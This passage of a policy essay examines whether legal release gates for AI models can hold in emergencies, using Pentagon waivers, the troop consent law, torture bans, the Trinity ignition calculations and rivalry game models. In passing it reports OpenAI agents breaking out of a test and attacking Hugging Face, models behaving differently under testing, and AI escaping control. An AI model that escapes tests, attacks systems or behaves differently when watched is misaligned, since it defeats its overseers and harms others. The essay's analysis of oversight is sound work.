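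Because the board can waive only "non-statutory" requirements, Congress can protect a test by putting it in a statute. Congress already requires realistic trials of major weapons before full production, and the board can't waive those trials. But many AI tools are too small or too commercial to count as major weapons. A statute requiring a test also doesn't keep the testers funded or their results public. In August the Pentagon ended its independent testing office's public reports, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

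### Autonomous weapons and urgent military need

Directive 3000.09, an internal Department of Defense policy, has a narrower waiver. It lets the deputy secretary waive the senior review of autonomous weapons for "urgent military need". The waiver is in the January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), and the Congressional Research Service (2026) described the same arrangement in March.

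The directive doesn't define urgent military need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require written reasons. The officials who may ask for the waiver are the same ones who would otherwise conduct the review. But the waiver covers only the senior review. Other parts of the directive still require realistic testing of the weapon and a check that it is lawful.

The Barrier Removal Board may have weakened that protection, since those duties are not statutory either. The under secretary responsible for the board is also a reviewer under the directive. The memo leaves unclear whether the board can waive something that the directive leaves to the deputy secretary to waive, or that no one may waive under the directive.

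Nobody outside the Pentagon knows how often the senior review has stopped a weapon. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to undergo it. Breaking Defense saw two possible explanations. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review, or officials had waived the review for those that did. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole. The first explanation would be just as troubling for the design of gates, because every proposed weapon would have avoided review without needing a waiver.

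The criteria for senior review exclude many systems. An autonomous weapon is one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". If an operator picks the target, the weapon is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. Supervised systems that defend bases or ships against incoming missiles don't need it either. The criteria also exclude software that recommends targets to people, although it may heavily influence their decisions. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through a Palantir system during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that selects targets and decides when to strike. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s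 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers a smaller update but agrees that people can't settle on what the term means.

Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver under the directive, and to give the reason, the system and the expected duration. The requirement also covers any successor to the directive, but if a new version dropped the senior review, there would be no waiver to report. Waivers by the Barrier Removal Board might also go unreported, because they might not count as waivers "under" the directive.

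A new version may be close. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, and no replacement seems to be public. Senator Ruben Gallego had asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would manage the risks of an update that "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation" (Gallego (2026)). He warned of friendly fire and civilian deaths, after which allies might close their bases to American forces. A Senate panel has approved its own rules, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If they become law, neither the board nor a new directive could remove them.

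### Anthrax vaccine and the consent of troops

American troops have already tested a statute of this kind in court during wartime. In December 1990, weeks before the Gulf War, the FDA issued a rule that gave the military a way to use unapproved products on troops without their consent. The rule took effect at once, and the FDA took comments afterwards. It covered a pill against nerve gas, which about 250,000 troops took, and a vaccine against botulism. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1991.

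Many veterans later became sick, and some suspected the pill was the cause. Congress responded with 10 U.S.C. 1107, which since 1998 has let only the president waive consent. The president must determine in writing, for example, that asking for consent would harm national security, and the waiver must concern a particular military operation. No president is publicly known to have signed one.

In 1998 the military also began compulsory anthrax vaccination, and it punished hundreds of people who refused. The vaccine had been licensed since 1970, but the main study behind it mostly concerned anthrax caught through the skin, and the Pentagon feared a weapon that soldiers would inhale. In 2003 six people sued anonymously in *Doe v. Rumsfeld*, arguing that the vaccine was unapproved for inhaled anthrax, so the military needed either their consent or the president's signature.

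On December 22, 2003, while American troops were fighting in Iraq, Judge Emmet Sullivan agreed and halted compulsory vaccination. Eight days later the FDA declared the vaccine effective against inhaled anthrax, and Sullivan lifted the order for everyone except the six plaintiffs. In October 2004 he threw out the FDA's decision because the agency had not given the public a proper chance to comment on it, and he halted compulsory vaccination again until it did.

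The Pentagon then turned to the new emergency use authorization. The FDA granted it in January 2005 on the condition that troops could refuse the vaccine without punishment, and about half reportedly refused. The agency took comments, completed its review in December 2005 and again found the vaccine effective. In October 2006 the Pentagon announced that it would resume mandatory vaccination of troops in high-risk areas.

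The gate stayed binding because the FDA had to complete the core check before the military could force anyone to take the vaccine. The FDA reached the same conclusion both times, so it's fair to doubt how open the second review was to a different result. Nobody attacked the troops with anthrax in those years, so it's unknown how much harm the delay would have done in an attack.

The bar was not absolute, since President Bush could have ended the dispute quickly by signing a waiver. But that would have made him personally responsible for giving soldiers a vaccine without their consent. Similarly, in August 2021, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin wanted to require COVID-19 vaccination and was ready to ask President Biden for a waiver by mid-September if necessary, but he ordered vaccination only after the FDA had fully approved the first vaccine. A waiver that one prominent person has to sign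 can evidently be hard to use, at least when the people affected are voters and soldiers.

### The ban on torture

Article 2(2) of the Convention against Torture allows no exception to the ban on torture, even for "a state of war or a threat of war" or any other public emergency. American law makes torture abroad a crime, with no exception for emergencies.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Justice Department lawyers left the ban on torture in place but narrowed the definition of torture. US law defines torture as an act specifically intended to cause severe physical or mental pain or suffering. In a memo of August 1, 2002, which John Yoo largely wrote and Jay Bybee signed, the lawyers counted physical pain as severe only if it matched the pain of serious injury, "such as organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death". They took this standard from a law about health benefits,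 which used similar words to describe a medical emergency. They also argued that Congress could not restrict how a wartime president interrogates enemies. Yoo had made a similar argument about surveillance.

A second memo of the same date approved ten techniques for use on one prisoner, Abu Zubaydah. They included waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a cloth on the prisoner's face so that he feels he is drowning. The CIA waterboarded him at least 83 times that month. The lawyers had concluded that the ban didn't apply, so no official had waived it.

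The first memo leaked in June 2004, and Jack Goldsmith, who had also challenged Yoo's surveillance opinions, withdrew it. A replacement that December rejected the "organ failure" standard but said the approved techniques would still have been lawful. The approval therefore had not depended on the narrow definition, and better wording alone probably would not have stopped officials who had already chosen the techniques.

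The reversal took more than a decade. In 2005 Congress banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment and limited the military to the methods in the Army's interrogation manual. President Obama extended that limit to the CIA by executive order in January 2009, and Congress put it into law in 2015. The manual lists the permitted methods, so a lawyer can't authorize others by redefining pain. The Justice Department did not prosecute anyone for using techniques its own lawyers had approved.

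Israel's Supreme Court took a similar approach in 1999. Since 1987 the security service had relied on a government commission's view that interrogators could use "moderate" physical pressure on suspected terrorists. Nine judges ruled unanimously that the service had no authority to shake prisoners violently or tie them in painful positions. They found no law that gave interrogators the power to use these methods, so they did not need to decide whether each one was torture.

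The judges still allowed an interrogator who used force to stop an imminent bombing to plead necessity if prosecuted, but the service could not turn that defense into a general permission in advance. Prosecutors rarely tested the defense. Israeli human rights groups have counted more than a thousand complaints since 2001 and almost no criminal investigations, so interrogators have had little reason to fear a trial.

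The Israeli ruling suggests writing the law behind an AI release gate as a limit on officials' authority. If officials had no power to release a model until the reviewer had certified certain tests, they would have to show a certificate. A ban on releasing "dangerous" models would leave room to argue about what "dangerous" means.

### What the AI texts leave outside

The main American bill that would ban unreviewed releases is S. 2938, Senator Hawley's plan for a testing program at the Energy Department. The U.S. Senate text would require developers to take part in the program and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. The fine would be at least $1 million a day. The bill contains no emergency waiver, so judged by its text, it belongs near the bottom of the ranking table, among the gates that are hardest to undo.

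The bill's requirement is much weaker, since a developer only has to take part in the tests and the model doesn't have to pass them. Officials would not need a waiver to release a model that had failed badly.

The bill defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer". This covers open-weight releases, but a developer may use an untested model internally for any purpose. The OpenAI agents that broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face were in internal use, so the ban would not have applied to them. In the hospital example, a response team might avoid the ban by running the model from the developer's own offices. The ban is also limited to deployment "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and a government lawyer could argue that defending the country is not commerce.

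The EU AI Act excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The EU had little choice about excluding national security, because its founding treaty leaves that to the member states. The act's preamble adds that a military system comes under the act once someone uses it for civilian or police work, even temporarily. The act therefore applies to a model that helps both soldiers and hospitals, but not to a version used only by an army's cyber unit.

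These exclusions matter as much as a bar on waiver, and often more, because an official who relies on one doesn't have to sign a waiver. If a lawyer advises that a use is exclusively for national security, that advice may never be disclosed. A law could reduce this problem by requiring officials to tell the outside reviewer, in secret if necessary, whenever they treat a frontier model as not subject to the gate.

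### What gives a bar force

The consent law worked because a court could enforce it. The soldiers had standing, meaning the right to bring a case, because they were the ones being injected. The judge could order the military to stop, and the question was narrow enough to answer from the FDA's files.

Only the Justice Department could enforce the TikTok law of 2024, which required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to American app stores. Congress allowed a single extension of up to 90 days. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Days later President Trump told the department not to enforce it, then renewed the instruction several times. The app stayed available for a year until a sale closed. Few others could show the injury needed to sue, so the law did very little despite its clear terms and large fines.

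| Rule | Clear definition? | Who could enforce it? | Could a court stop the act in time? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent law for troops | Mostly | Troops under orders | Yes | Held |
| Torture ban, 2002 to 2004 | No | In practice only the Justice Department | No, the prisons were secret | Failed |
| TikTok law | Yes | In practice only the Justice Department | None did | Unenforced for a year |
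| S. 2938 | Yes, but narrow | The government | The bill provides only for fines | Not yet law |

A fine is a poor substitute for a court order. A developer with $5 billion a year in revenue takes in almost $14 million a day, so the minimum fine in S. 2938 would cost it about 7% of its revenue. A government that wanted the release could also decline to collect the fine.

Since a model's future victims can rarely sue, an AI law would need other plaintiffs. Congress could let state governments or hospital staff sue, the latter when their employer orders them to use an unreviewed model. Courts might still reject some of these plaintiffs for lack of a concrete injury. Judges may also question whether a federal reviewer can sue another part of the government, since they may see the case as a dispute within the executive branch.

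### Does an absolute bar invite secrecy?

Officials who believe that thousands of lives depend on breaking a rule will sometimes break it. If the rule has no lawful exception, they have a strong reason to hide what they did, and then nobody reviews or corrects the decision. In 2005 a senior CIA official ordered the destruction of 92 videotapes of interrogations. The law professor Alan Dershowitz argued after 2001 that judges should issue "torture warrants" because torture would happen anyway and a warrant would at least leave a record.

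A lawful exception doesn't guarantee openness. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act had an emergency procedure and a clause that prohibited surveillance by any other route, and the Bush administration secretly bypassed both. The legal scholar Oren Gross has proposed keeping the ban absolute and expecting officials who break it in an extreme case to admit it publicly and ask for forgiveness. This preserves the rule, but it depends on officials having the courage to come forward, which the record of secret programs gives little reason to expect.

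A bar on waivers can also be worthwhile even if some officials violate it. Suppose officials want to skip the review in 20 emergencies. If waivers are easy to get, they skip it openly all 20 times. Under an absolute bar, they comply 16 times and secretly break the law four times. Leaving aside the harm from delay, the bar does more harm only if a secret release is on average more than five times as harmful as an open one. That is possible, because outsiders wouldn't know there was a model to switch off.

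The harm from delay could still outweigh the benefit of forbidding waivers, which is a reason to keep the bar narrow. It could forbid anyone to publish a model's weights before the reviewer has completed the core check, since no later review can reverse publication. For hosted access by named hospitals, the law could allow a waiver that only the president may sign, with a copy sent to the reviewer the same day. Officials facing a real attack would then have a lawful option that helps the hospitals almost as much as a full release, and they would find it harder to justify a secret release.

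## The atmospheric ignition calculations before the Trinity test

The gates discussed so far rested on a law or at least a written policy, but one of the best-known safety checks of the Second World War had neither. Before the United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test of July 16, 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could start a nuclear reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere and kill everyone. They worked in secret and were building the bomb themselves.

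### Teller's question

In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, gathered a small group of theoretical physicists in Berkeley to judge whether an atomic bomb was feasible. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023) recounts the traditional account, in which they quickly decided that it was and spent the rest of the meeting on the hydrogen bomb. An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei, such as uranium, in a process called fission. A hydrogen bomb uses the heat of a fission explosion to start fusion, in which light nuclei merge and release energy. Edward Teller, who was already exploring this idea, asked whether the same heat might make the nitrogen in the air fuse.

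Oppenheimer was alarmed and went to see his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on vacation in Michigan. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the two decided to continue work on the bomb, because German scientists might be building one too, and to calculate the risk as the work went on. The magazine dates this meeting to July 1943, but the physicist Hans Bethe placed it in 1942, which fits the timing of the Berkeley discussions better.

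Bethe had worked out the main fusion reactions in the sun, so he was well qualified to check Teller's idea. In a 1991 interview, printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he said that he had found the idea "just incredibly unlikely" and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Teller later had Emil Konopinski, another physicist from the Berkeley meeting, study the question in more detail at Los Alamos.

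### Why the air does not burn

Nitrogen nuclei repel each other because they all carry a positive charge. They can fuse only if they collide very fast, which means that the air must be extremely hot. For the reaction to spread, each region of burning air must also produce energy faster than it loses it. Most of the loss comes from electrons, which give off radiation when they swerve past nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that the energy escapes and no longer heats the nitrogen. The physicists therefore compared two rates:

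*safety factor = energy lost per second / energy produced per second*

If the factor is above 1, the reaction dies out. At a factor of 1.6, for example, fusion replaces only about 63 of every 100 units of energy that the hot air loses.

The fullest account of the calculation is LA-602, a report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. For instance, they assumed that two nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they touched, and that every fusion would release as much energy as the most worrying of the possible reactions. Even so, energy losses exceeded energy production at every temperature. They were bothered only that the safety factor, the ratio of losses to production, fell as the temperature rose, to a low of about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees.

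No bomb could heat the air that much. Bethe (1946), in an article for the public, put the temperature of the air around an atomic bomb at roughly a million degrees, well below the 20 million or so at the center of an ordinary star. Konopinski and his coauthors thought the hot region would also need a radius of about 57 meters, or the fast particles from each fusion would escape before heating more nitrogen. Even if all the energy went into the air, heating that much of it to the dangerous temperature would take the complete fission of some 1,500 metric tons of material, compared with the roughly one kilogram that fissioned in the Trinity bomb.

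*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* left open a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way than the one it analyzed. It also warned that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred meters might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. It recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental data.

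### What they knew before the test

LA-602 is dated August 14, 1946, 13 months after the test, so it can't have been the basis for going ahead. The best evidence of earlier work is the official history of Los Alamos, *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), written in 1946 and 1947. It says physicists gave the matter "the most careful attention" in the project's early period, using the highest reaction rates that theory allowed. They calculated that at about 35 billion degrees the reaction would fall short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60. Because the history was written around the same time as LA-602, the factor of 60 may come from that report.

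Other documents support the earlier date. In October 1945 Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risks had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions then depended on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller was trying to reassure Fermi about the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make the earlier calculation sound weaker. But the letter shows that conclusions existed before the test. Konopinski and Teller apparently also wrote a report in 1943, which does not seem to be public.

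The physicists had therefore probably done the core calculation by 1943, and some of them were certain of the result. Bethe said that at Trinity he worried only about whether the bomb would work. Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. But James Conant, a chemist who helped run the wartime research effort, briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited when the flash lasted longer than he expected.

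### Three in a million

Three in a million was the highest chance of destroying the world that Compton would accept, though many accounts report it as the scientists' estimate of the risk. The number comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage, in which Compton told Buck that he would not have proceeded if the chance had been more than "approximately three in one million". Buck added that the calculated figure was slightly lower, but the article does not give the exact figure.

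Bethe rejected even that version. He wrote in the 1970s that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He also told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations. Nautilus casts doubt on how much of the interview took place, because many quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. The surviving calculation doesn't support the number either. It produces a ratio of losses to gains, but includes no way to convert a ratio of 60 or 1.6 into a probability.

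Bethe may have overstated how settled the question was in 1945, though. Time magazine quoted him telling a Senate committee after the war that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", which is weaker than impossible. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment printed in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023), suspects that Bethe was tired of the subject by 1991 and played down the lingering concerns. Three in a million is best treated as a limit Compton may have had in mind, since nobody is known to have calculated it.

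### If the argument itself is wrong

A calculated risk is reliable only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a standard formula from probability theory:

*P(X) = P(X|A) · P(A) + P(X|not A) · P(not A)*

Here *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means the argument is sound. *P(X|A)*, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, is the only number a safety report provides. The second half of the formula covers the case where the theory, the model or the arithmetic is wrong.

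Suppose a report puts the risk at 3 in a million. If there is a 1% chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk in millionths is

*3 × 0.99 + 1,000 × 0.01 ≈ 13*

More than three-quarters of this comes from the possibility of a flaw. The table keeps the 1 in 1,000 fixed and varies the other numbers, which are all invented.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Total risk if the report says 3 in a million | Total risk if the report says zero |
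|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 1% | 13 in a million | 10 in a million |
| 10% | 103 in a million | 100 in a million |

In the last two rows, it makes little difference whether the stated risk is Compton's limit or Bethe's "impossible". The chance of an error matters much more, so a reviewer should spend most of the available time looking for errors.

A 1% chance of a flaw is plausible. Ord and his coauthors cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. In physics, a particle collider in New York ran for five years on a safety argument with an unnoticed gap. The Berkeley group also made mistakes. In 1942 it concluded, according to Chadwick and colleagues, that one method for a hydrogen bomb was "guaranteed to work", but the bomb took another decade. When experimenters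 first measured how readily two heavy forms of hydrogen fuse, the rate was so high that Bethe at first did not believe it.

The weak point of the formula is *P(X|not A)*, because people have very little idea what value to give it, as Ord and his coauthors accept. For ignition it was probably far below 1 in 1,000, because several separate facts prevented the reaction. Even if the physicists had underestimated how easily nitrogen fuses, the bomb would still have been too small and too cool to ignite the atmosphere. Bethe also pointed out that stars contain the same elements at higher temperatures and burn them very slowly.

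A second team with a separate argument lowers the risk. If it also has a 1% chance of error, and the errors are unrelated, both teams will be wrong only once in 10,000 cases, and the total in the example falls from 13 to about 3.1 in a million. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller had Gregory Breit's group redo the ignition calculation from first principles, and the group reached essentially the same conclusion. In 1975 the Livermore weapons laboratory simulated a 375-megaton explosion with reaction rates far above the measured ones. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) reported that fusion in the air stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. These checks leave no real doubt that Bethe was right, but they came six and 30 years after the Trinity test.

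#### Castle Bravo

Nine years after Trinity, weapon designers at Los Alamos missed an important reaction. On March 1, 1954, they tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They expected about 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, and got 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers expected only the lighter one, lithium-6, to contribute much. The heavier lithium-7 also reacted and supplied a large part of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

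The Bravo designers were experts who knew the stakes and used sound theory, but their model left out a reaction. The ignition calculation could have failed the same way, though it had more protection because it served a different purpose. The Bravo designers wanted the most accurate yield they could get, so omitting a reaction made their answer wrong. Konopinski and his coauthors only had to show that a reaction in the atmosphere would die out, so they could assume the worst about each uncertain number and still reach a conclusion. A safety review should use worst-case calculations like this where it can, since a moderate mistake is less likely to reverse the result.

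### Would a bad answer have stopped the test?

As a release gate, the ignition check had a precise standard, that energy losses had to exceed energy gains, but it was weak in other ways. It began only because Teller happened to ask whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The reviewers were building the bomb, and Teller also wanted to build a much larger one. No law required a review, nobody outside the project could veto the test, and LA-602 stayed classified until 1973. No known document states what the project would have done if the check had failed.

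Some evidence suggests that a bad answer would have affected the decision. Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior at once instead of keeping it within a small group, and if Buck's article is roughly right, Compton was prepared to stop. The physicists also had a stronger reason to be honest than most officials who release an AI model will have, because a wrong answer would have killed them and their families.

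But work on the bomb continued while they calculated. Compton and Oppenheimer had justified this by the threat of a German bomb, but Germany surrendered in May 1945 and the test went ahead in July. By then the project had cost close to $2 billion, and the war with Japan was continuing. If Bethe is right that Compton never saw the calculations, the senior official who knew of the risk of ignition had no way to check the answer himself.

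A clear prediction that the air would ignite would almost certainly have stopped the test. A borderline result is harder to judge. If the safety factor had come out at 0.9 under the exaggerated assumptions, the physicists would have replaced some of them with more realistic ones until the factor rose above 1. That might have been good physics, but they would have been choosing assumptions when a bomb was ready to test. The gate probably held, but the favorable answer came in 1942, before there was a bomb to test, so nobody had to make this choice or accept a result they disliked.

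In a 1946 article, Bethe wanted a detailed new check before any test of an improved bomb design, although he thought existing bombs were safe "by enormous margins". An AI law could similarly provide that a model's clearance does not carry over to its successor.

### The comparison with AI

By the day of the Trinity test, the physicists who had studied whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere had concluded that it would not. People who write about AI often use the test as a warning. In a comment on a 2026 petition called "Pacing the Frontier", Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the Manhattan Project thought it might ignite the atmosphere and ran the test anyway. Zhao's fear that competition with China will lead AI developers to take terrible risks may be justified, but Trinity is not a good example of that kind of risk-taking.

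The physicist Max Tegmark and his coauthors treat the case as an example to follow in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that a very powerful AI escapes human control. They call the story about Compton apocryphal and give his figure as 3 in 100,000, ten times the one in Buck's article. They want a number for AI that could inform policy the way Compton's supposedly did, and their case for it doesn't depend on the anecdote.

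The paper also notes that the danger may recur. Trinity was a single test, but developers keep building new models. If each new system has a chance *p* of escaping control, the chance of keeping control of all *n* systems is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. With a 1% risk every month, that chance would be about 89% after a year and 55% after five. A risk limit that looks strict for one release can therefore allow far too much risk over a series of releases.

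The comparison fails mainly because the physicists could calculate their answer. They knew the forces between nuclei well, and where they lacked data they could assume the worst value that theory allowed. AI researchers have no equation for whether a model will misuse its access to a hospital network. Some AI models also behave differently when they are being tested, which nitrogen does not. A Compton constant would depend on how well people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using the proposed supervision methods in production.

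*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that risk managers often have to rely on experts' rough probability estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice. That is a good reason to act on estimates of a few percent, and the paper notes that claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. But the argument can't support a legal limit of three in a million, because no panel of experts could tell that risk from one a hundred times larger.

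AI reviewers can still borrow the habit of assuming the worst. Researchers in a field called AI control design safeguards that should work even if the model tries to defeat them. For the hospital model, the reviewer would assume that it will try to do damage and test whether it could succeed, given the network access and monitoring planned for it. The reviewer then doesn't have to predict whether the model would try, but still has to find out what it can do. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that nobody has yet demonstrated a complete safety case of this kind for a powerful model.

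## Whether a legal gate can bind a state facing an existential rival

Fear of a German atomic bomb kept the Manhattan Project going while its physicists were still checking whether a bomb could ignite the air. A government that thinks a rival could conquer or destroy it may likewise decide that it cannot wait for an AI release gate. Vetoes, deadlines and bars on waiver all depend on officials obeying the law when it goes against them. Officials are least likely to do so when they believe the country's survival is at stake.

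### The skeptical argument

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi Party, made the most radical case that law can't bind a state in an emergency in *Political Theology* (1922). He argued that laws are general rules for situations the people who wrote them could imagine. An extreme emergency is one they did not foresee, so the rules can't determine when it has begun or what to do about it, and somebody has to decide both. "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception," Schmitt wrote. On this view, a release gate binds a government only while the government agrees that times are normal.

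The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reach a similar conclusion on more practical grounds in *The Executive Unbound* (2010). They argue that in a crisis, members of Congress and judges know they lack the president's information, staff and speed, so Congress hurriedly passes broad emergency laws and judges defer until the danger has passed. They think presidents are still restrained, but that elections and the need for public trust provide most of the restraint that lawyers attribute to law.

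Skeptics can cite many wartime cases in which the law failed to restrain the government. In 1861 President Lincoln let the army hold suspects without charge. Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled that only Congress could authorize this, but Lincoln continued the detentions. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast.

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer argues that leaders may override even the ban on attacking civilians in a "supreme emergency", when a catastrophe such as a Nazi conquest is close. If he is right, a threat to a state's survival would surely also excuse skipping a five-day test.

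A skeptic about AI gates can add that the first state to field a much more capable model may gain a permanent lead. If so, a state that obeyed its own gate and came second could not recover by abandoning the gate later.

### Why law still matters

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize the mills to keep the army supplied with steel. On June 2 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no such power. Truman thought the decision was badly wrong but gave the mills back the same day. The workers then went on strike for 53 days.

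Skeptics can explain much of this without appealing to law. Truman was very unpopular by then, and Congress had already given him another option, the Taft-Hartley Act, which could have delayed the strike by 80 days. Losing in Korea also would not have ended the United States, so we can't infer from this case what a president would do in a war that might. Still, Truman accepted a ruling that he believed would hurt troops in the field, which by Schmitt's test made the Supreme Court the sovereign that June.

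Law also constrains a state through the people who carry out its orders. A statute gives them a reason to refuse and exposes them to prosecution under a later government if they obey. The Justice Department lawyers who objected to the secret surveillance program in 2004 could point to a clause that earlier legal opinions had left out, and the soldiers in *Doe v. Rumsfeld* could point to the consent law. Most of law's influence probably leaves no record, because government lawyers drop unlawful options before a president hears of them. The effect is therefore hard to measure, and a skeptic can reasonably doubt how large it is.

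In a 2009 article, the political theorist Stephen Holmes questioned whether emergencies call for discretion. He pointed out that hospital emergency room staff follow strict protocols because they are working too fast to think everything through. A nurse who doesn't check a patient's blood type before a transfusion can kill the patient sooner than the bleeding would. The same reasoning favors choosing the tests for an emergency release before the emergency begins.

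Walzer's exception also applies only when the danger is both imminent and catastrophic and no other defense is available. Walzer thought Britain could justify bombing German cities when it was fighting almost alone, but not later in the war, when it had powerful allies and better targets. An attack that is shutting down hospitals today might meet that standard, but a technology race that may last ten years does not, however serious the rival is.

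### A model of two rivals

Suppose two states each have a gate and must choose whether to keep it or waive it. If both keep it, each gets 3, in arbitrary units of security. If both waive it, neither gains an advantage and each gets 1. If only one waives it, that state gains an advantage and gets 4, while the other gets 0. Any state that waives its gate also risks an accident with an unreviewed model, which lowers its payoff by *a* on average.

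| One state's choice | Rival keeps its gate | Rival waives its gate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 3 | 0 |
| Waive | 4 − *a* | 1 − *a* |

If the rival keeps its gate, a state does better by waiving when 4 − *a* is more than 3. If the rival waives, it does better by waiving when 1 − *a* is more than 0. Both conditions hold only when *a* is less than 1. In that case each state does better by waiving no matter what the other does, and each ends up with 1 − *a* instead of the 3 it would get if both kept their gates. When *a* is more than 1, each state does better by keeping its gate, even if its rival waives.

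In the model, a law against waiver adds a penalty *c* for leaders who break it. They then waive the gate only if *a* + *c* is below 1, so when *a* is 0.7, a penalty of 0.4 is enough to keep the gate in place. But a leader who expects an invasion won't worry much about prosecution, so *c* shrinks just when the penalty is needed. Posner and Vermeule make roughly this point.

Officials' beliefs about *a* therefore matter more than how strictly the law is worded. Suppose an accident really causes an average loss of 2, but both governments think the loss is 0.5. Both waive the gate, and each ends up with −1. Convincing test results could have prevented this without any change in the law. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes the line "speed wins" from the Pentagon's AI strategy. Leaders who think this are in effect assuming that *a* is small.

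States have kept strict safety gates during a dangerous rivalry when they took the accidents seriously. In April 1963, the US submarine *Thresher* sank with 129 people aboard. Although the Navy was competing with the Soviet Union under the sea, it responded with the SUBSAFE program, which certifies the parts that keep water out of a submarine and let it surface. The Navy has never lost a certified submarine. In 1968 it lost the uncertified *Scorpion* and its crew of 99. The Navy had postponed the boat's full safety work to get it back to sea sooner, but nobody knows whether that caused the sinking.

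Those accidents harmed the Navy's own crews and ships. An AI accident could mostly harm hospitals, companies or other countries, and officials may leave such losses out when they estimate *a*.

#### When second place looks fatal

The model's payoff of 0 for falling behind is too mild for an existential rival. If falling behind costs 5, so that the state that keeps its gate alone gets −5, the best choice depends on what the rival does:

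| Accident cost *a* | Best choice if the rival keeps its gate | Best choice if the rival waives |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Waive | Waive |
| Between 1 and 6 | Keep | Waive |
| Above 6 | Keep | Keep |

In the middle row, each government wants to do whatever the other is doing. Let *q* be the probability that one government assigns to its rival having waived. With *a* at 2, keeping the gate gives it 3 − 8*q* on average and waiving gives it 2 − 3*q*, so keeping is better only while *q* is below 20%. Two governments that would both rather keep their gates could therefore both waive them out of suspicion. A stricter law in one country would reassure the other only if the other could see that officials were obeying it.

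Governments have often overestimated rivals badly enough to cross such a line. In the late 1950s American politicians warned that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, but by 1961 satellite photographs showed only a handful. Fear of a German bomb drove the Manhattan Project, but Germany never came close to building one.

### Treaties with emergency exits

Drafters of arms treaties have faced this problem for decades, and two well-known treaties take opposite approaches. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets a country leave if the country itself decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its "supreme interests". It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain what the events are.

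North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. The crisis led to a 1994 agreement that froze North Korea's plutonium production for about eight years. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving and that only one day of the notice period was left. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The notice period gave other governments time to bargain once, but it could not stop a country that had decided to leave.

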